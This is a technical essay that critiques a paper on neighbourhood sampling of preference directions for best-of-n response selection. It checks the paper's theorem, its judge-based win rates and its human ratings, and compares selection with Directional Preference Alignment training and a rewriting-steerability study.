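Requiring Sᵢ to dominate T even after subtracting L·αᵢ would repair the theorem. Mao and colleagues give a bound on the loss, 2R·sin(αᵢ/2), where R is the greatest possible length of a reward vector. With two scores from 0 to 100, R is about 141, so the bound is 12 points at 5°, 25 at 10° and 73 at 30°, and no realistic neighbour would lead by 73 points.

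The true limit is lower because the bound ignores the signs of the scores. In the example, the loss is 0.134 × helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity, which can't exceed 13.4 points on this scale. For a neighbour at 60°, the limit is 36.6 points. A 13.4-point lead would still be large for a 30° change in the prompt to produce, but it is conceivable.

Another problem with Assumption 1 is that scores along different directions aren't on a common scale. Haoxiang Wang, the first author of the directions paper, published the reward model with a model card that includes a sample response scoring 69.0 for helpfulness and 35.9 for verbosity. That response scores 69.0 along 0°, 77.7 along 30° and 74.1 along 45°. If a model wrote this same text whatever direction was in its prompt, drawing from a neighbour would make no difference to the user. Yet the neighbour at 30° would satisfy Assumption 1 by 3.5 points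 for a target at 45°, while the neighbour at 0° would fail it by 8.7 points for a target at 30°.

Assuming directly that Tᵢ dominates T would be simpler. The proof would then be correct as it stands, without Assumption 2, and researchers could easily check the premise because the program already computes every candidate's target score in step 3. But the premise would contain most of the conclusion, since for k = 1 it directly implies that the neighbour's response is better on average. The theorem would add only that the advantage remains when we take the best of several responses.

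In the abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference page, Mao and colleagues say that the strategy yields a higher expected best score "under mild conditions", though they call it "provably superior" in another version. The conditions are that nearby directions correspond to better-trained regions of the model and that scores change smoothly with small changes in angle. They also say in the appendix that placing neighbours at a small angle doesn't by itself make their responses better.

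To support Assumption 2, the paper takes scored responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, rotates each response's direction by 5° or 10°, and compares the scores before and after. Depending on the model, the correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 at 5° and 0.93 to 0.96 at 10°. The paper treats these results as support for using the method at a radius of 30°, but does not measure the correlation there. If the two attributes were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would equal the cosine of the angle, which is 0.996 at 5°, 0.985 at 10° and 0.87 at 30°. The measured correlations at 5° and 10° are lower than these values, so the correlation at 30° may be below 0.87.

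Correlation is also the wrong measure here because it doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. If every score fell by ten points after the rotation, the correlation between the scores before and after would be 1, even though that loss can cancel the neighbour's advantage.

The correlations may not concern verbosity, because Mao and colleagues may have used the reward model's sixth output instead of its verbosity score, as noted earlier. Wang's model card labels that output UltraFeedback's overall score. The scoring prompt lists six attributes with verbosity last, which may explain the mix-up. For the sample response, the verbosity score is 35.9 and the sixth output is 63.8.

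### Does the advantage grow with k?

Mao and colleagues add a corollary that the advantage grows as the neighbours' responses get better and as k increases. The first claim is correct if "better" means higher target scores. For the second claim, they argue that an extra sample raises the best score by more when it comes from the better pool. But the best score in that pool is already higher, so a new sample is less likely to beat it.

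A simple case shows that the advantage can shrink. Let target scores be uniform between 0 and 1, so F(x) = x, and let each neighbour's target scores have the distribution function x². Since x² ≤ x on this range, the neighbours dominate. The expected best of k is k/(k + 1) for single-direction sampling and 2k/(2k + 1) for the neighbours, so the advantage is

2k/(2k + 1) − k/(k + 1) = k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)).

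The neighbours' advantage in expected best score is 0.167 for k = 1, 0.107 for k = 3 and 0.076 for k = 5. The better of two target draws also has distribution function x², so the best of k neighbour responses has the same distribution as the best of 2k target draws. The extra k draws add less as k grows because both pools' best scores approach the maximum of 1. A win rate would not show this decline, since the best neighbour response beats the best of k target draws two times in three for every k.

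The result is different if target scores follow a normal distribution in both pools. If the neighbours' scores are c points higher on average with the same spread, the advantage is c points for every k. If the averages are equal but the neighbours' standard deviation is 12 points instead of 10, the advantage is zero for k = 1, about 1.1 points for k = 2 and 2.3 for k = 5. In this model the advantage grows with k only if the neighbours' scores are more spread out. But a wider normal distribution also has more very low scores, so it doesn't dominate the narrower one, and the proof doesn't apply to the only case where the advantage grows with k as the corollary claims.

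### Neighbours on the far side of the target

The proof requires every neighbour to be at least as good as the target. For a target outside the training range, some neighbours are closer to that range and others are farther away. Neighbours within 30° of a target at 45° range from 15° to 75°. Wang's model card for the preference-conditioned model suggests a helpfulness weight of at least 71 out of 100, which corresponds to angles of up to 45°, but the weight at 75° is only 26.

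If distance from the training range makes responses worse, the neighbours beyond 45° should do worse than the target, so by the coverage argument, Assumption 1 should fail for them. In the main text, Mao and colleagues state Assumption 1 only for neighbours closer to the average training direction, but in the formal version it applies to all k. Their appendix also describes a sample neighbourhood of d − 1 pairs for d attributes, with the members of each pair on opposite sides of the target. With two attributes, that gives one neighbour on the near side and one on the far side.

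Targets at small angles may have even more far-side neighbours. A 30° radius around a 10° target extends to −20°, but the verbosity weight is negative below 0°, and Mao and colleagues describe the weights in their prompts as integers from 0 to 100. If their program drops directions with negative weights, the target's neighbours lie between 0° and 40°, and most of them are farther from the training range than the target is.

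The method can still work when some neighbours are worse than the target. Suppose a response scores 60 or less with probability 0.5 at the target, 0.2 at a near-side neighbour and 0.8 at a far-side neighbour. The probability that both responses score 60 or less is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for two draws at the target, but 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for one draw from each neighbour. The product of k probabilities is never larger than their average raised to the power k, so the theorem's conclusion holds whenever the average of the Fᵢ(t) is at most F(t) for every t. Anyone who trusts the coverage argument could also leave out the far side and draw only from directions between the target and the training range.

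Far-side neighbours might also help. A model that reacts weakly to the verbosity weight will write too little for a user at 45°, and a prompt at 75° may push it to the length this user wanted. The winning responses would then tend to come from the far side, whereas they should come from the near side if coverage is the cause. Recording which neighbour supplied each winner would show which happens more often.

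### Diversity as a rival explanation

In the last numerical example, the two neighbours are no better than the target on average, but together they beat it because they differ. Another possible explanation for neighbourhood sampling is therefore that different prompts produce a more varied pool, which often has a better best response. Mao and colleagues partly rely on this idea when they say they chose 30° because smaller angles gave too little diversity.

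Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, studied this effect on problems with right and wrong answers. (They are a separate group from the Wang and colleagues of the directions paper.) They prove that varied prompts lower the chance that all n responses are wrong, provided that the success rate on a given question varies from prompt to prompt and no prompt is much worse overall than the original.

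Suppose prompt A gives a wrong answer 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and prompt B does the reverse. Two draws with prompt A are both wrong 81% of the time on the first question and 1% on the second, or 41% on average. One draw with each prompt gives two wrong answers 9% of the time on either question. The prompts are equally accurate on average, so the whole gain comes from using both. The same reasoning applies to preference directions if we count a response as right when its target score is above some threshold.

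In their experiments, the gain depended on what they added to the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem on a set of programming problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1% with an unchanged prompt and 89.9% when the prompts contained varied problem-solving instructions. Adding lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" gave 81.6%, so irrelevant text did not help. In another test, they added texts ranging in relevance from baking ideas to an exact repetition of the question. Ideas relevant to the task worked best, while the two extremes either made no improvement or lowered performance.

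Two more results help to rule out simpler causes. Wang, Chen and colleagues found noticeably lower success with one idea than with 50 or 100, so variety mattered as well as content. They also found that varied prompts helped at every sampling temperature they tried, from 0 to 1.4. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and raising it is the usual way to get more varied responses.

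This evidence applies only partly to preference directions. The programming tests counted a problem as solved if any of the 100 attempts passed, whereas Mao and colleagues use an imperfect reward model to choose which one of five responses to return. Preference scores also have no sharp line between right and wrong.

Varying the wording of the prompt while keeping the target weights in every version would be the best control for separating the two explanations, because it adds variety without moving closer to the training range. The table gives the expected results for this control and two other comparisons, each against five ordinary draws at the target.

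| Five candidates from | If coverage is the cause | If diversity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five wordings of the prompt, all with the target weights | No gain | Gain |
| One neighbour nearer the training range, used five times | Gain | No gain |
| Five neighbours of a target well inside the training range | Little or no gain | Gain |

Some of the new wordings might be better prompts, so the experimenter should first check that single responses to them score about the same, on average, as single responses to the original. Both causes may also operate at once. The first two rows would then both show a gain, and the sizes of those gains would indicate how much each cause contributes.

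## How large should the neighbourhood be, and does it help in practice?

Mao and colleagues compared neighbourhood sampling with single-direction sampling in 72 settings. According to their main judge, neighbourhood sampling won more than half of the comparisons in every setting. Many of the wins were narrow, and the average advantage was only about half as large according to a second judge.

### The experiments

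The 72 settings combine three models, three sets of prompts and eight target directions. DPA-v1-Mistral-7B is Wang and colleagues' preference-conditioned model. The other two models were not trained on directions. Zephyr-7B-Beta was trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on example answers to instructions. According to its model card, DPA-v1-Mistral-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, so comparing the two gives some idea of what training on directions changes.

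The prompts came from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518). The targets ran from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°. For each prompt and target, both methods drew five candidates, and neighbourhood sampling used a radius of 30°.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was the main judge. It received the prompt, the two selected responses in random order and the two weights, and answered A, B or tie. It was instructed that a false or unsafe response should lose regardless of its length.

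Two details of the setup could affect the results. Mao and colleagues put a shorter standing instruction before the weights than Wang's card recommends, so the preference-conditioned model may follow the weights less closely. They also don't report the sampling temperature. A low temperature would favour neighbourhood sampling, because single-direction sampling gets all its variety from the randomness of generation. At a temperature near zero, its five candidates would be almost identical, while neighbourhood sampling could still produce five different ones.

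### Results by model and angle

The table gives neighbourhood sampling's win rate in per cent, and the averages are over all eight angles. The last column is for the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

| Model | Prompts | 10° | 30° | 45° | Average, GPT-4o-mini | Average, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-conditioned | UltraFeedback | 55.1 | 59.3 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 53.3 |
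| Preference-conditioned | HelpSteer | 56.1 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| Preference-conditioned | HelpSteer2 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Zephyr | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Zephyr | HelpSteer | 51.7 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Zephyr | HelpSteer2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
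| Mistral-Instruct | HelpSteer | 54.3 | 57.1 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 52.1 | 66.7 | 94.3 | 65.4 | 58.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the preference-conditioned model gained on all three sets of prompts, and gained most at 45°. Zephyr gained little at any angle. Mistral-Instruct's results depended heavily on the prompts, with a win rate at 45° of 52.4% on UltraFeedback and 94.3% on HelpSteer2.

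These win rates are easier to interpret as extra samples. Suppose all candidates come from one distribution and the judge ranks responses exactly as the projected score does. Then the best of m draws beats the best of five with probability m/(m + 5), by the same argument that gave n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. A win rate of 52% is equivalent to taking about 5.4 draws at the target instead of five, 59.7% to 7.4 draws, and 69.1% to 11. A sixth draw gives 6/11, or 54.5%, which is the highest win rate Zephyr reached with this judge. Real judges sometimes pick the lower-scoring response, which pulls win rates towards 50%, so the true equivalent number of draws may be higher.

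### A second judge and human raters

Claude had the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini and judged everything three times. Over all 72 settings, neighbourhood sampling had a mean win rate of 53.6% with Claude as judge and 57.4% with GPT-4o-mini. With Claude as judge, the win rate was below 50% in two settings, both with Zephyr.

For the preference-conditioned model on HelpSteer, the trend depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini's figure rises steadily to 64.3% at 45°. Claude's stays between 58% and 59% from 15° to 35°, then drops to 51.5% at 40° and 52.2% at 45°. On the other two datasets, Claude's figures are highest at 45° but reach only 57.6% on UltraFeedback and 60.9% on HelpSteer2.

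Mao and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare responses to HelpSteer2 prompts at two angles. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

| Model | Angle | GPT-4o-mini | Claude | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-conditioned | 20° | 57.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Zephyr | 20° | 53.6 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20° | 58.9 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
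| Preference-conditioned | 45° | 68.8 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
| Zephyr | 45° | 54.5 | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 45° | 94.3 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The 45° rows are the best evidence for the method. All three kinds of judge found a large gain for the preference-conditioned model and for Mistral-Instruct, and almost none for Zephyr. At 20°, the workers found no real gain for the preference-conditioned model, the only one of the three trained to use directions.

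The workers earned one cent per comparison. At a minute each, that is 60 cents an hour, so they had little reason to read two long answers carefully. Random clicking would pull the results towards 50%, so it can't explain 72.1% or 85.5%. A shortcut such as picking the longer answer could.

Their instructions also defined verbosity as "how appropriate the length and level of detail is" and warned against needlessly long answers. The selection rule instead gives a higher score for more verbosity, without limit. At 45°, a response 10 points more verbose and 9 points less helpful gets the higher projected score, yet a worker following the instructions might reject it as padded. The human results therefore show that people found the selected answers helpful and suitably long. That may matter more to a user than the projected score, but the theorem doesn't address it. GPT-4o-mini and Claude received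 a weight for verbosity but no definition of it.

### Why does the advantage grow with the angle?

Mao and colleagues take the rise as support for Assumption 1, reasoning that the model gets worse as the target moves away from its training range, so the neighbours help more. Win rates alone can't establish this, because they compare two methods at the same angle. They would rise just as much if single-direction responses stayed equally good and neighbourhood responses improved. Each method's average projected score at each angle would be more direct evidence. The program already computes these scores to make its selection, but the published results are all win rates.

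Mistral-Instruct's results count against this explanation. It has no training directions to move away from, yet its win rate on HelpSteer2 rises more steeply than any other. Comparing it with the preference-conditioned model, which was trained on directions, doesn't support the explanation either, because the result depends on the dataset. At 45°, the preference-conditioned model has a higher win rate than Mistral-Instruct on UltraFeedback (69.1% against 52.4%) but a lower one on HelpSteer2 (68.8% against 94.3%).

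Wider neighbourhoods could explain part of the rise. If the program drops negative weights, the neighbours span only 40° for a target at 10° but the full 60° for a target at 30° or more. The prompts would then become more varied as the target moves from 10° to 30°. But the preference-conditioned model's win rate keeps climbing past 30°, even though the range stops growing there.

Length is another possible cause. For a target at 45°, the neighbouring prompts at steeper angles specify much more text than the user asked for. The weight on verbosity in the judge's instructions also grows, from 0.17 at 10° to 0.71 at 45°, so a long answer helps more at larger angles. Zephyr listed 50 synonyms for "beautiful" with neighbourhood sampling, compared with 10 in the single-direction response. If length is the main cause, five draws at one steeper angle, such as 60°, might do as well as five neighbours.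 Average response lengths would be a simple check, but the paper doesn't report them.

If Mao and colleagues mistook the overall quality score on Wang's card for verbosity, as discussed earlier, then neither method selected for length, and any extra length would have come from the prompts. The comparison would still be fair, because both methods used the same rule.

The 94.3% is too large for any of these explanations. By the earlier conversion, a user would need 83 draws at the target instead of five to get that win rate. GPT-4o-mini's quirks can't explain it, since Claude and the human workers also gave figures above 80%. But the same model with the same weights reached only 52.4% on UltraFeedback prompts. The single-direction responses on HelpSteer2 may have had a fault, such as truncated or repeated text, and reading a few dozen pairs should show whether they did. Without the results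 at 40° and 45°, this model's HelpSteer2 average falls from 68.0% to 61.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 58.7% to 52.7% with Claude. Mao and colleagues claim win rates of up to 69% in their abstract, which matches the preference-conditioned model's best result and leaves out the 94.3%.

### How reliable are the figures?

A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points on HelpSteer2's 518 prompts (√(0.5 × 0.5/518)) and 1.1 points on UltraFeedback's 2,000. A single HelpSteer2 result must therefore exceed about 54.3% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only one of Zephyr's eight results there does, by 0.2 points. Eight results above 50% are stronger evidence together than any one of them, but they are not independent tests because they share the same prompts.

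GPT-4o-mini's figures vary less than expected from this error. On HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the win rates for all three models rise at every step from one angle to the next, 42 steps in total. Zephyr's win rate on HelpSteer rises by only 0.3 to 0.5 points at each step. Eight independent results with such a slight trend and a standard error of 2.2 points would rise at every step less than one time in a thousand. Claude's figures for the same model and prompts move up and down, as expected. From 20° to 40°, they are 51.6%, 49.8%, 51.5%, 50.0% and 55.4%. Reusing responses from one target to the next might explain the smoothness of GPT-4o-mini's figures, because it would make nearby results move together, but Mao and colleagues don't mention doing this. The explanation may be in their released code and data.

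Some of the averages are also inconsistent. The average for Mistral-Instruct on HelpSteer2 is 67.3% in the text, 65.4% in the summary table, and 68.0% when calculated from the eight separate results. Seven of the nine GPT-4o-mini averages in the summary table are too low by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and two of Claude's are too high by 1.3 and 2.5. These errors don't change which method wins, but differences of a point or two between settings mean little. The paper also describes the spread around Claude's averages as variation between the three runs, but most of the values match the variation between angles, so the amount Claude's verdicts changed from run to run is unknown.

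The paper doesn't explain how it counted ties. Suppose neighbourhood sampling wins 225 of 518 comparisons, loses 193 and ties 100. Its win rate is 53.1% if ties count as half a win, 53.8% if they are dropped, and 43.4% if they count as losses. Counting ties as losses seems unlikely, because every reported figure is above 50%. Dropping ties would exaggerate the advantage, and the effect would be large if ties were common.

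One of the paper's examples raises a different doubt about the judge. A user wrote "explain master slave replication nsql", where "nsql" was probably a misspelling of NoSQL, a family of databases. Both of Mistral-Instruct's responses explained NSQ, a messaging system. GPT-4o-mini chose the neighbourhood response, and Mao and colleagues call it more technically accurate, although both responses probably answered the wrong question.

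Mao and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2026. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Choosing the angular radius and k

A small radius gives prompts nearly the same as the target's, so the method differs little from single-direction sampling. A large radius gives more variety, but more of the responses suit a preference the user doesn't have.

The best radius depends on the model. Suppose a model always writes as if the angle in its prompt were 30° lower, so a user at 45° gets a response suited to 15°. With a radius of 30° and five evenly spaced directions, the prompt at 75° produces exactly what the user wanted. With a radius of 20°, the highest prompt is at 65° and its response suits 35°. With a radius of 40°, the top two prompts are at 65° and 85°, and their responses suit 35° and 55°. The closest response is therefore 10° off at a radius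 of either 20° or 40°. If the model followed its prompt perfectly, every neighbouring prompt would miss the user's direction and the best radius would be zero.

A larger k requires more generations and, within a fixed radius, puts the neighbours closer together. Five directions spread evenly over 30° on each side of the target are 15° apart, while 13 directions are 5° apart. The weights are 87 and 50 at 30°, and 82 and 57 at 35°, which may have the same effect on a 7B model. At that spacing, another neighbour helps about as much as another draw from a direction already in use.

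Mao and colleagues varied each setting separately on HelpSteer2, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over eight directions.

| Model | k = 3, 30° | k = 4, 30° | k = 5, 30° | k = 5, 20° | k = 5, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-conditioned | 54.3 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| Zephyr | 49.4 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 56.4 | 56.2 | 67.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 |

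Five neighbours and a radius of 30° worked best for all three models. This supports using those values as a starting point, but it doesn't show that five is the best number, because no run used more than five. No run changed both settings at once either, so three neighbours might work better with a narrower radius.

The results for k = 3 and k = 4 are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether single-direction sampling also had fewer candidates. If it kept five, the comparison was uneven, because with equally good candidates the best of three beats the best of five only 37.5% of the time. Zephyr's 49.4% would then be a good result. If both methods had three candidates, 49.4% would mean the neighbours gave no advantage.

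The jump at k = 5 is strange in either case. Going from three neighbours to four changed the win rate by 0.2 points for both Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, but going from four to five added 3.9 points for Zephyr and 11.1 for Mistral-Instruct. If the candidates were equally good and the comparison pool stayed fixed at five, the first step should add about 7 points and the second about 6. The unexplained results at 40° and 45° may account for Mistral-Instruct's jump. If both fell to 50%, its average over the eight angles would drop from 68.0% to 58.3%, close to its figures at the other settings. The averages alone aren't enough to tell whether those two results caused the jump.

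Mao and colleagues label the eight directions v3 to v10, but define only v1 to v8. The preference-conditioned model's 60.8% equals its average over v1 to v8 in the main results, so the labels probably come from an older numbering of the same directions.

The choice of settings may also have inflated the main results. Mao and colleagues say they chose 30° in pilot runs. If those runs used the HelpSteer2 test prompts, the figures at 30° are high partly because they were the highest of several noisy ones. This matters most for Zephyr, whose win rate was between 48.5% and 50.1% at every other setting.

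The results differ between radii, which suggests how the unpublished part of the algorithm works. If the algorithm kept the five closest directions from a dense set, it would select the same neighbours at 20° and at 40°, and the radius would have no effect. So unless the differences are noise, the neighbours must have been spread out over the radius.

Users of the method can compare many settings with one batch of responses. For example, they could draw five responses to each of 100 typical prompts at every 5° from 0° to 75°, for a total of 8,000 generations, and store the reward vectors. For a target at 45°, they can then resample the stored scores to estimate the expected best score for any radius up to 30° and many values of k. They can also include single-direction sampling and five draws at a steeper angle in the comparison. The result depends on the reward model, so people should still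 compare some of the selected responses before adopting the settings.

### More than two attributes

With d attributes there are d − 1 independent ways to turn away from the target, and each pair in the sample neighbourhood mentioned earlier covers one of them. To build the pairs, Mao and colleagues choose unit vectors u₁ to u_{d−1} at right angles to the target v and to one another, and an angle ε, and define the neighbours as

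cos(ε)·v + sin(ε)·uᵢ and cos(ε)·v − sin(ε)·uᵢ.

This gives 2(d − 1) neighbours, all at angle ε from the target, so there are 2 for two attributes, 8 for five and 18 for ten. The number grows linearly with d, whereas covering every direction within the radius at a fixed spacing would take exponentially many neighbours.

In an example with three attributes (helpfulness, verbosity and coherence), the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and ε = 30°. Suitable vectors are u₁ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). The neighbours from u₁ are (0.12, 0.99, 0) and (0.92, 0.39, 0), which change the balance between helpfulness and verbosity. Those from u₂ are (0.52, 0.69, 0.5) and (0.52, 0.69, −0.5). The last one directs the model towards a less coherent answer, although the user gave coherence no weight. The projected score also gives coherence no weight, so the selection step would not penalise the lower coherence.

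Being close to the target doesn't make the neighbours' responses better. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer 2(d − 1) neighbours to some other number.

With more attributes, the neighbours may also be less well aligned with the direction that would help. Suppose the model responds better to directions on one side of the target, and let w be the unit vector at right angles to v that points that way. A neighbour built from uᵢ moves towards w only in proportion to w · uᵢ. In the worst case w is at equal angles to all the uᵢ, and with d attributes even the best neighbour moves only 1/√(d − 1) as far towards w as a neighbour built from w itself would. That fraction is 1 for two attributes, 1/2 for five and 1/3 for ten. With ten attributes, half of the 18 neighbours would also move away from the better region.

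An operator who knows which directions the model saw in training can avoid this by choosing u₁ to point from the target towards those directions. One or two neighbours along that line might then help more than the full set of 18. Mao and colleagues ran no experiments with more than two attributes, so neither option has been tested.

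## How does selection compare with training a model to follow a direction?

Selection requires generating n responses to every prompt, whereas training takes a lot of computation once and then needs only one response per prompt. In the closest available test, training also gave better results than choosing the best of 128 samples, although that test did not use the projected score to choose among them.

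### How Directional Preference Alignment works

The training method of Wang and colleagues, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), produces one model for a whole range of directions. It looks for the model parameters that maximise the average projected score

E[v · r(x, y)],

where x is a random prompt, v is a random direction and y is the model's response to both. The angle of v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0° and −45°.

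The reward model is built on Mistral-7B, and DPA reduces its ten outputs to two scores. The verbosity score is HelpSteer's verbosity rating, and the helpfulness score is the average of UltraFeedback's four attribute ratings. Mao and colleagues report using HelpSteer's helpfulness output instead, so they probably selected responses using a different definition of helpfulness from the one used to train the model they tested.

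The training data come from best-of-n selection. In rounds two to four, the steps are as follows.

1. Take each prompt in one half of UltraFeedback and draw five directions for it.
2. Put each direction in the system prompt and let the current model write 16 responses.
3. Keep the response with the highest projected score along that direction and discard the other 15.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model to reproduce the kept responses, with their directions in the system prompt.

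The starting model had been trained on example conversations and could not follow a direction, so the first round needed another source of responses. Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model (explained below) on the other half of the prompts. It generated 80 responses to each prompt as they varied the levels of helpfulness and verbosity they requested.

The two halves of the dataset alternate between rounds, so the model that writes the responses has never trained on those prompts and can't repeat memorised answers. About 15% of the fine-tuning data in each round are original UltraFeedback responses, which help the model keep its earlier abilities.

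Fine-tuning thus teaches the model to write in one attempt what it previously produced as the best of 16. F(t) is again the probability that a single response scores t or less. If a model copied the winners perfectly, its single responses would have the distribution F(t)¹⁶, and another perfect round would raise the exponent to 256. After perfect rounds two, three and four, one response would be as good as the best of 16³, or 4,096, responses from the round-one model.

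In the normal model used earlier, the best of 4,096 draws lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16. Real fine-tuning falls short of this because the model copies imperfectly and has to apply what it learned to new prompts. But the calculation shows how repeated rounds can reach responses that would otherwise take an impractical number of samples to find.

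### What the trained model achieved

Wang and colleagues compared DPA with its starting model, a SteerLM model and Zephyr-7B-Beta. Zephyr was trained from the same starting model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The validation test used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ten directions, with two responses for each pairing of prompt and direction. The reward model scored every response for helpfulness and verbosity.

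From the first round onwards, DPA had a better trade-off between the two scores than the three methods it was compared with, and the trade-off improved with each round. The paper gives the range of tested directions as 0° to 45°, but a minus sign is probably missing, since training covered 0° to −45°.

This result shows that the training raised the scores it was meant to raise. It is weaker evidence that the responses were better, because the reward model that scored them had also selected the training examples.

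AlpacaEval 2.0 provided a more independent check. It has 805 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo judges each response against one it generated itself. The fourth-round DPA model beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences, so a model that fits the reward model closely won't necessarily score well with GPT-4-turbo. They also say that such judges commonly favor long answers. This could add to the gap, because DPA trains for brevity at every angle below 0°.

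Neither test included best-of-n from the starting model, so the DPA results don't show whether training beats selection. The released model may also differ from the one in the paper. Its model card lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the starting point, whereas the paper describes starting from the checkpoint used to make Zephyr.

### Exact targets and mixed weights

SteerLM, a method from 2023, also puts numbers in the prompt, but they are the scores the response should receive. During training, the model sees each prompt together with the reward vector of an existing response and learns to write that response. A user can then ask for specific scores, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1.

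The drawback is that there may be no response with the requested scores. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, which can hardly be very helpful if it is only a few words long. Requesting scores outside the range of the training examples can lead to uncontrolled output. A direction avoids this problem because it sets no target score, and there is always a highest projected score among the responses that a model can write.

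The validation test may have exposed SteerLM to this weakness more than necessary. Wang and colleagues chose five verbosity values and paired each with the highest helpfulness score found alongside it in UltraFeedback. A pair achievable for one prompt could be impossible for most others. Lower helpfulness targets might have given SteerLM better results.

Rewarded soups, another method from 2023, mix the parameters of several models. A developer trains one model for each attribute, all from the same initial parameters. For a user with weights w₁ and w₂, the program builds a model with parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the trained models. This model then generates each answer once, in the ordinary way. But the developer has to store a full model for every attribute and build a new mixture for every new set of weights.

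A preference direction can't always serve as the mixing weights. The two trained models are close to their common starting point, so 0.8θ₁ − 0.6θ₂ would shrink most parameters to about a fifth of their normal size and ruin the model. The developer would instead train one model for helpfulness and one for brevity, then mix them with positive weights that add up to one. Keeping the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.57 and 0.43. This mixture isn't guaranteed to give the best response along the direction, because the direction weights scores, not parameters.

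### A direct comparison on rewriting text

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, compared selection and training on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to rewrite a text to make it, for example, harder to read but no more formal. Fixed formulas scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. There was no reward model, so errors in a learned score could not affect the comparison.

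Let z₀ be the scores of the original text, z* the scores the user wants, and ẑ the scores of the rewrite. The study uses three measures, and zero is the best value for each.

- Steering error is the distance between the result and the target, ‖z* − ẑ‖.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error along the requested change, divided by the size of the requested change, ‖z* − z₀‖.
- Orthogonality is the part of the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the size of the actual change, ‖ẑ − z₀‖. It measures side effects.

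Suppose a text scores (0.4, 0.4) for difficulty and formality, and the user wants (0.8, 0.4). The model returns a rewrite at (0.7, 0.6). It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved by (0.3, 0.2), a distance of 0.36, so orthogonality, the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, is 0.2/0.36 = 0.55.

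The first test of selection used all four attributes and 2,048 requests, each to change three of them. Best-of-n returned the rewrite with the lowest steering error. With four samples per request, the small model had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025 that gave one response per request. The small model had an advantage because the program selected its rewrites with the same formulas that later graded them.

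Drawing more samples reduced the error slowly. Each doubling of n lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so after the five doublings from 4 samples to 128, it was still at least 0.25.

Chang and colleagues used only reading difficulty and formality for the comparison with training, and each request was for a change in one of them. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 3,072 requests. For each request, the model wrote 64 rewrites, and training used the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest. DPA, in contrast, learns only from winners. The table gives the averages for 1,024 requests about texts that were not in the training data.

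| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| One response, after training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A single response from the trained model had little more than half the steering error of the best of 128 responses from the untrained model. Most of the improvement came from lower miscalibration. Returning the text unchanged would give a miscalibration of 1, so the untrained model, at 0.986, made almost no progress towards the target on average. Selection from such a model is limited because few of its samples are near the target.

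Training did not reduce side effects. Average orthogonality was 0.160 for the trained model, slightly higher than for a single response from the untrained model, and 0.121 for best-of-128. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table assigns that value to best-of-128.) The comparison with the untrained model is misleading because that model copied the original text for 135 of the 1,024 requests, and a copy has no side effects. The trained model never copied. If those copies count as zero, the untrained model's other responses averaged about 0.169, close to the trained model's average.

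One rewrite shows how the side effects arise. The trained model was asked to make a news text less formal, and it added adverbs and interjections, which lower the formality score. These words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes at once, which the model had not been trained on. Harder texts tend to be more formal, and some requests followed this correlation while others went against it.

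| Orthogonality | Requests with the correlation | Requests against it |
|---|---|---|
| One response, before training | 0.216 | 0.330 |
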